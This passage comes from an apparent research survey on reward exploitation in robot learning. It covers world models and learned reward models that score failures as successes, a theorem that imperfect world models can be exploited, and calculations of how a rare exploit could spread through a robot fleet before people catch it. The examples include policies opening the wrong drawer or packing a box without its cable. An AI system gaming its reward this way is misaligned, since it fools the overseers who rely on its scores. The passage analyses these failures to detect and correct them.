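A drop in false successes doesn't prove that a world model has improved. On one group of longer LIBERO tasks, the repaired model could hardly tell successes from failures. It gave success-like values to only 2.5 percent of failures, but it also scored 99.4 percent of successes as failures.

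### When the video generator is the policy

*Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of reward exploitation, which arises when reinforcement learning trains the world model itself. The policy is the video generator, its actions are the steps that turn random noise into a video, and its reward is a score for the finished video. No robot moves during this training, so the number of robot episodes can't limit what the generator learns to exploit.

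In one of the four examples, blur, shadows or an obstruction hid physical defects in the video, but a general-purpose video reward model still gave its visual quality 0.79 out of 1. The generator could therefore get a good score without producing a successful grasp, if its video hides whether the grasp happened.

During training with two such reward models, rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range, and video quality hardly improved. The examples therefore show that bad videos can score well, but not that such videos became steadily more common.

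Li and colleagues' alternative reward combines scores for the task, physical plausibility and image quality. A clear and plausible video of a robot achieving nothing would therefore earn 0.3 out of 1, so they set the reward to zero when the task has visibly failed or when essential parts of it aren't visible. A similar rule could help with a physical robot whose arm sometimes blocks the camera.

### Why an imperfect world model can mislead

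*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a general definition of model exploitation. Let J(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns in reality, and Ĵ(π) the average that the world model predicts, using the same reward function. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

A world model can rank a worse policy above a better one. For example, a policy that grips the handle might open a drawer in 60 percent of real attempts, while one that brushes past the handle might open it in 10 percent. If the world model predicts 60 percent for the first policy and 90 percent for the second, training inside it will favour the worse policy.

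The paper proves that on a large set of policies, such as one that contains every small variation of some policy, any world model that distinguishes between policies at all must reverse the order of at least one pair, unless it ranks them all exactly as reality does. A coarse world model therefore can't miss only some of the differences between these policies without reversing others.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. At each point, one direction of change increases real reward fastest and one increases predicted reward fastest. If those directions differ anywhere, some small change raises predicted reward while lowering real reward, and the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rankings must be identical. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a real robot, because the proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions and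 a neural network can't represent every possible policy. But the argument about directions gives good reason to expect the same problem there.

Choosing from a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, apart from degenerate cases, any finite list of policies permits an imperfect proxy reward function that never reverses the true ranking of two policies. The same conditions don't guarantee that an imperfect world model with this property exists.

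These theorems establish that a reversed pair exists, but not how large the reversal is or how likely training is to find it. The two policies might succeed in 80.1 and 80.2 percent of real attempts, a difference that would hardly matter. Or the reversal might involve strange movements that no ordinary starting policy would approach. The number of episodes doesn't appear in the theorems.

In practice, the most important pair of policies to compare is the policy before training and the policy after it. In VLAW, WoVR, HaWMPO and World-VLA-Loop, the trained policy had a higher average success rate in physical tests as well as in the world model. Pairs that the world model ranks in the wrong order must be common in some mathematical sense, but these before-and-after pairs were not among them when judged by average success rate.

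The paper also relaxes its definition to allow a tolerance, ε, and derives a *safe horizon*, a planning length within which exploitation cannot exceed that tolerance. A simpler calculation shows why length matters. Suppose an episode's reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each predicted chunk of video introduces an error with probability at most δ. After H chunks, the predicted success rate can be wrong by at most about H × δ. If one policy has a higher predicted success rate than another, its real success rate can therefore be lower than the other's by at most 2 × H × δ.

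A full-length episode on WoVR's Franka arm contains about 20 chunks. With an error rate of one in a thousand per chunk, the possible loss is 4 percentage points. With one in a hundred, it is 40 points, but starting five chunks before the end would reduce it to 10. The guarantee holds only if δ covers every action the policy might try. This assumption is the one most likely to fail when training pushes the policy towards unfamiliar actions.

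### How real episodes can expose the errors

*DexWAC* (2026) describes starting each imagined episode from a real observation and keeping it short so that errors have less time to accumulate. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) identifies model exploitation as the characteristic failure of training inside a world model and recommends allowing updates only where the model has enough support.

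Even a short imagined episode can contain the decisive error. *VLAW*'s first world model showed 11 of 20 failures as successes in clips only five seconds long, which is more time than a grasp takes to succeed or fail.

A more accurate world model can improve a policy without additional training episodes. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares policies trained with two world models, using the same numbers of real and imagined episodes for each. Policies trained with the model that followed actions more closely had final success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher on four physical tasks. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so the individual gaps are uncertain, but all four favoured the same model.

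These results are a problem for the simplest form of the budget hypothesis, because imagined practice removes much of the limit on search, yet the outcome still depends heavily on the accuracy of the models. None of these experiments varied the number of imagined episodes over a wide range while keeping both models fixed and counting each kind of failure. Such an experiment would be much easier to run than the same one on a real robot, since the extra episodes need only computing time. It could show whether exploitation keeps growing after 10, 100 or 1,000 imagined episodes per real one.

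Testing on the physical robot can catch an exploit of the predicted dynamics before anyone deploys the policy. If a policy succeeds in 90 percent of imagined episodes but only 50 percent of real ones, a few dozen real trials are enough to reveal the problem. A rarer exploit could go undetected even in VLAW's 50 attempts per task.

An exploit of the reward model needs a different check, because the reward model also accepts the behaviour on the real robot. Suppose the policy learns to open the wrong drawer and the reward model ignores which drawer the instruction names, as Robometer did. New real episodes will help the world model predict more accurately how the wrong drawer opens, but the reward model will keep accepting the result until somebody labels those episodes as failures and retrains it. VLAW did retrain its reward model on labelled episodes, but only in the first round, before the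 policy had learned anything from imagined episodes.

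## Fleet deployments: when many robots pool their episodes

A fleet can collect far more real episodes than one robot can. If the robots share a policy, each robot's attempts help train all the others, so the sample budget is no longer small, even without a simulator. Real episodes don't fix a faulty reward by themselves, so if the small budget is what keeps exploitation rare on hardware, large fleets should show more exploitation.

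### The first large fleets

*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) reports that QT-Opt, the project that taught robots to grasp objects from a bin, used over 500,000 attempts on several robots. In MT-Opt's own system, seven robots practised 12 tasks, such as lifting a toy carrot or placing food on a plate. Of the early fleets, this one comes closest to testing the hypothesis, because a learned visual reward scored the attempts. A network scored the last camera image of each episode as 1 or 0 for each task. People had trained it on examples of finished tasks and near misses, such as an object next to the plate instead of on it.

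Those examples weren't enough. As the robots practised, the network made mistakes on images with new lighting or backgrounds, and on situations the robots had discovered. People kept labelling these images and retraining the network, and eventually had about 5,000 labelled images per task. So practice did uncover errors in the reward, as the hypothesis predicts. But Kalashnikov and colleagues don't report how many of these errors were false positives, or whether the policy had started to exploit them. Because they kept repairing the reward, their results can't show what would have happened after the same amount of practice with a fixed one.

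In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) trained robots to move misplaced rubbish into the correct bin. Twenty robots collected 540,000 episodes in four months at practice stations, and 23 robots in three office buildings added 32,500. People labelled the practice episodes from images, marking whether the robot had sorted an object, and the learning algorithm used these labels directly as the reward.

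Herzog and colleagues gave a reward only if the object had started in the wrong bin. Otherwise, a robot could have earned a reward by picking up an item that was already in the correct bin and dropping it back in. They also gave the policy a memory so that it could take the starting bin into account. A reward network that receives only the last image, like the one in *MT-Opt*, couldn't distinguish this exploit from correct sorting, because the final scene looks right in both cases.

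The waste-sorting study reports no visible exploitation in half a million episodes, but people judged success, so there was no learned reward to exploit. The study also measured true reward without relying on their labels, by comparing the weight of misplaced waste in the offices before and after the robots' visits. It fell by 53 and 52 percent in two early deployments but by only 39 percent in the last one. By then more people were back in the offices and the waste had become much more varied, so the smaller drop isn't clear evidence of overoptimization.

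### Fleets in 2025 and 2026

Recent fleets usually start from a pretrained vision-language-action model. *π∗0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, introduced a training method called RECAP for such models. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. The *advantage* of a short movement is then

reward during the movement + V(situation after) − V(situation before).

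RECAP marks a movement as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold. The policy learns from all movements, positive or not, with the mark as an extra input, and the robot can then set that input to positive to generate movements of that kind. *ExToken* (2026) points out that this replaces the usual reinforcement learning update with supervised learning.

*SOP* (2026) connects a fleet to a central learner that updates the policy while the robots work. Its two training methods are RECAP and HG-DAgger, which imitates human operators' corrections. Wang, Li and colleagues built on this system at the robot maker AgiBot in *Learning while Deploying* (2026). Sixteen two-armed robots practised eight tasks for about 60 robot-hours in total, and one shared policy reached an average score of 95 percent, up from 88 percent before this practice and compared with 76 percent for imitation alone.

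In some of these tasks, the robot had to find a named grocery item among others, so it could fail by choosing the wrong object. On one of them, success rose from 70 percent with imitation to 100 percent. The whole gain came from training on stored data before the fleet started practising, so it isn't evidence about the fleet's own practice. An episode earned 1 if it ended in success and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues don't state whether people or a network assigned these labels during training, so it is hard to count their result for or against the hypothesis.

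They also used a critic to guide the policy, and a critic can be wrong even if every success label is right. But if the critic overrates a situation, the robots go there, fail and receive a reward of 0, which lowers the estimate. More attempts don't correct a wrong label, because repeating the behaviour produces the same wrong label.

The largest of these recent runs is in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), where 96 AgiBot G2 robots completed 9,834 episodes in one day. Their task was to put a phone and its accessories into a box and close it. Operators labelled every episode as a success or failure, and the policy imitated only the successes. For each failure, the system took a clip of up to three seconds from just before the end, searched the stored successes for similar moments, and trained more often on those. The success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent in tests on two robots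 that were not used in training.

This study also varied the number of robots while keeping the practice time per robot the same, so larger fleets had more episodes. With 16 robots, success reached only 86.7 percent. With eight, which produced the least data, the policy ended up worse than it had started, probably because it had too few successes of the right kind to imitate. The reward came from human labels, so the drop was not a case of overoptimizing a learned reward model, though it could have been mistaken for one if such a model had been used.

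*Learning from Fleet Experience* also describes a 2025 system by Ghasemipour and colleagues that is closer to what the hypothesis requires. It predicts how many steps remain until the task is done and uses this prediction as a reward and as a success detector, so a fleet can practise with little supervision. A direct test would be to run a fleet like this for much longer with the reward frozen and have people count each kind of outcome.

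### A calculation for 1,000 robots

The figures here are calculated for a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 100 episodes a day, close to the average of 102 in the phone-packaging run. The fleet would produce 100,000 episodes a day. An exploit with a base rate of 1 in 100,000 episodes would occur once a day on average, with a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once on any given day. A single robot at the same pace would take 1,000 days on average to produce it, and a 300-episode run would have a 0.3 percent chance of producing it.

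The same arithmetic gives the number of occurrences to expect in the fleets that have already run:

| Fleet | Robots | Episodes | What decided success | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt | Several | Over 500,000 | Pictures of the bin before and after | Over 5 |
| MT-Opt, lifting any object | 7 | About 750,000 | Learned visual reward | 7.5 |
| Waste sorting, practice stations | 20 | 540,000 | People | 5.4 |
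| *Learning while Deploying*, one 8-hour run | 16 | 1,604 | Success labels, source not stated | 0.02 |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one day | 96 | 9,834 | People | 0.1 |

The older fleets had fewer robots than the largest recent one but collected far more episodes, partly because their tasks were shorter and their projects ran for months. We could therefore infer almost nothing about exploits this rare from seeing no exploits in either of the 2026 runs, even if the reward had been learned.

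A fleet also practises in more places. If an exploit works only with the camera position found at one in ten workstations, most single robots could not use it, but among 96 robots at randomly chosen stations, at least one almost certainly could.

### From one occurrence to every robot

A mistake that happens once a day does little harm by itself. Suppose a robot closes a phone's box without putting the charging cable in. The policy won't imitate the mistake if an operator notices it and labels the episode a failure, but if a learned reward depends only on whether the box is closed, the episode enters the training data as a success.

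Even then, the exploit's influence depends on the algorithm. If a policy succeeds in 79.2 percent of episodes and imitates all its successes equally, one round can increase an accepted exploit's share by at most a factor of 1.26, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 79,200. That factor approaches 1 as the success rate approaches 100 percent. RECAP can be more selective. Wang and colleagues' version set the threshold so that 30 percent of movements counted as positive, so an exploit's movements could make up a share of the positive data up to 3.3 times their share of all the data.

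Choosing successes by their similarity to failures could greatly increase the effect of a wrong label. Suppose the robots make the same mistake 100 times and the reward labels it a success once. The other 99 episodes are correctly labelled failures, and for each one the method searches the stored successes for similar moments. The mislabelled episode would often be among the closest matches, so the policy would train on it far more often than on a typical success. The operators' labels in the phone-packaging run may have been accurate enough to avoid this, but a learned reward might not be.

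If all 1,000 robots learned separately, an exploit found by one robot would appear in one of that robot's 100 episodes that day and leave the other 999 robots unaffected. When the robots share a dataset and a policy, the same episode is one in 100,000 and has much less influence on the update, but every robot receives the updated policy. Updates can spread quickly. In an eight-hour run of Wang and colleagues' system, half of all episodes were available to the learner within 41 seconds, and a new policy typically reached a robot 38 seconds after its release.

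### What a fleet learns about its own mistakes

A larger fleet also produces more failures that people can label and more chances for someone to notice an exploit. Failures made up about a third of the 652 hours of data that Wang and colleagues had before their fleet started practising. In most of these failures, operators deliberately guided the robots through ways the task could go wrong. Failed episodes can also improve reward models. Liang and colleagues found that adding them made Robometer more accurate.

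Corrections can also apply to past episodes. *MT-Opt* stores the robots' episodes, and its success network can score them again for a different task. A repaired network could rescore them in the same way and remove false successes that earlier updates had used. A robot that learns only from its newest episodes can't do this.

A larger dataset may not contain the examples needed to correct a particular error. A reward model trained on a thousand more videos of a robot opening the right drawer won't necessarily learn how to score a video of it opening the wrong one. Robometer's training data included over a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot, many of them failures, and it still rewarded opening the wrong drawer in Luo and colleagues' simulator.

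An experiment by Kalashnikov and colleagues suggests why the kind of failure matters. They trained one policy to lift a toy sausage using 12,000 successes and 4,600 failures, and it succeeded in 3 percent of attempts. Their 12-task policy had the same sausage successes but could also learn from up to 740,000 failures from the task of lifting any object. In many of those, the robot had picked up something other than the sausage. This policy succeeded in 39 percent of attempts. Some of the gain probably came from training on 12 tasks and balancing the data, rather than from the wrong-object examples.

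On the six tasks with the least data, average success was 50 percent when only similar tasks shared episodes, 42 percent when no tasks shared them, and 21 percent when all tasks did. Kalashnikov and colleagues think that sharing across all tasks added irrelevant failures, which diluted the informative ones. A reward model trained on everything a fleet records might have the same problem, since thousands of missed grasps could dilute a few wrong-object failures.

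As a policy improves, recognised failures also become a smaller part of the data. At 98.3 percent success, 100,000 episodes contain 1,700 failures. An exploit that the reward accepts is counted among the 98,300 apparent successes, which people have less reason to check.

Some errors would remain no matter how many labels were added. If the reward model receives only an image of the closed box, a complete package looks identical to one missing a cable. Telling them apart would require an earlier image or another camera.

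### When the search outruns the correction

Checking every episode would be expensive for a large fleet. If a person needs ten seconds per video, 100,000 episodes take 278 hours, a full working day for 35 people. A company with 1,000 robots would have good reason to use a learned reward and have people check only a sample.

Suppose that they check a random 1 percent of episodes and that 20 labelled examples of an exploit are enough to repair the reward. The exploit starts in 1 of every 100,000 episodes, and its share grows by a factor of 3.3 with each daily update, the most that a RECAP-style threshold of 30 percent allows.

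| Day | Exploits among 100,000 episodes | Found so far, checking 1 percent | Found so far, checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 4 | 37 | 0.5 | 52 |
| 6 | 410 | 6 | 590 |
| 8 | 4,600 | 65 | 6,500 |

If people check every episode, they find the twentieth example of the exploit on day four, when the fleet performs it 37 times a day. If they check 1 percent of episodes, they find the twentieth example on day eight, when the fleet performs the exploit about 4,600 times a day. Real growth would probably be slower and less regular, but people who checked fewer episodes would still find the exploit later in its growth.

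The exploit must also score better than the behaviour it replaces, or training won't make it more common. An exploit that does score better is likely to spread before people correct the reward when the policy changes faster than they retrain the reward, and when the number of episodes they check doesn't grow with the fleet. Choosing episodes carefully can make up for a small number of checks. Singh and colleagues' method of showing people the states with the highest predicted success would reveal an exploit early if it scored above ordinary successes, but not if it scored about the same.

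Testing each new policy before the whole fleet uses it also slows the search. At Herzog and colleagues' practice stations, a new policy took over data collection only if it performed better than the last one. Such a test can stop a policy that has become worse overall, but it will often miss a rare exploit. Herzog and colleagues measured sorting success over 360 attempts. An exploit that occurs once in 1,000 episodes would have about a 70 percent chance of never appearing in a test of that size. In a fleet making 100,000 attempts a day, it would occur about 100 times daily.
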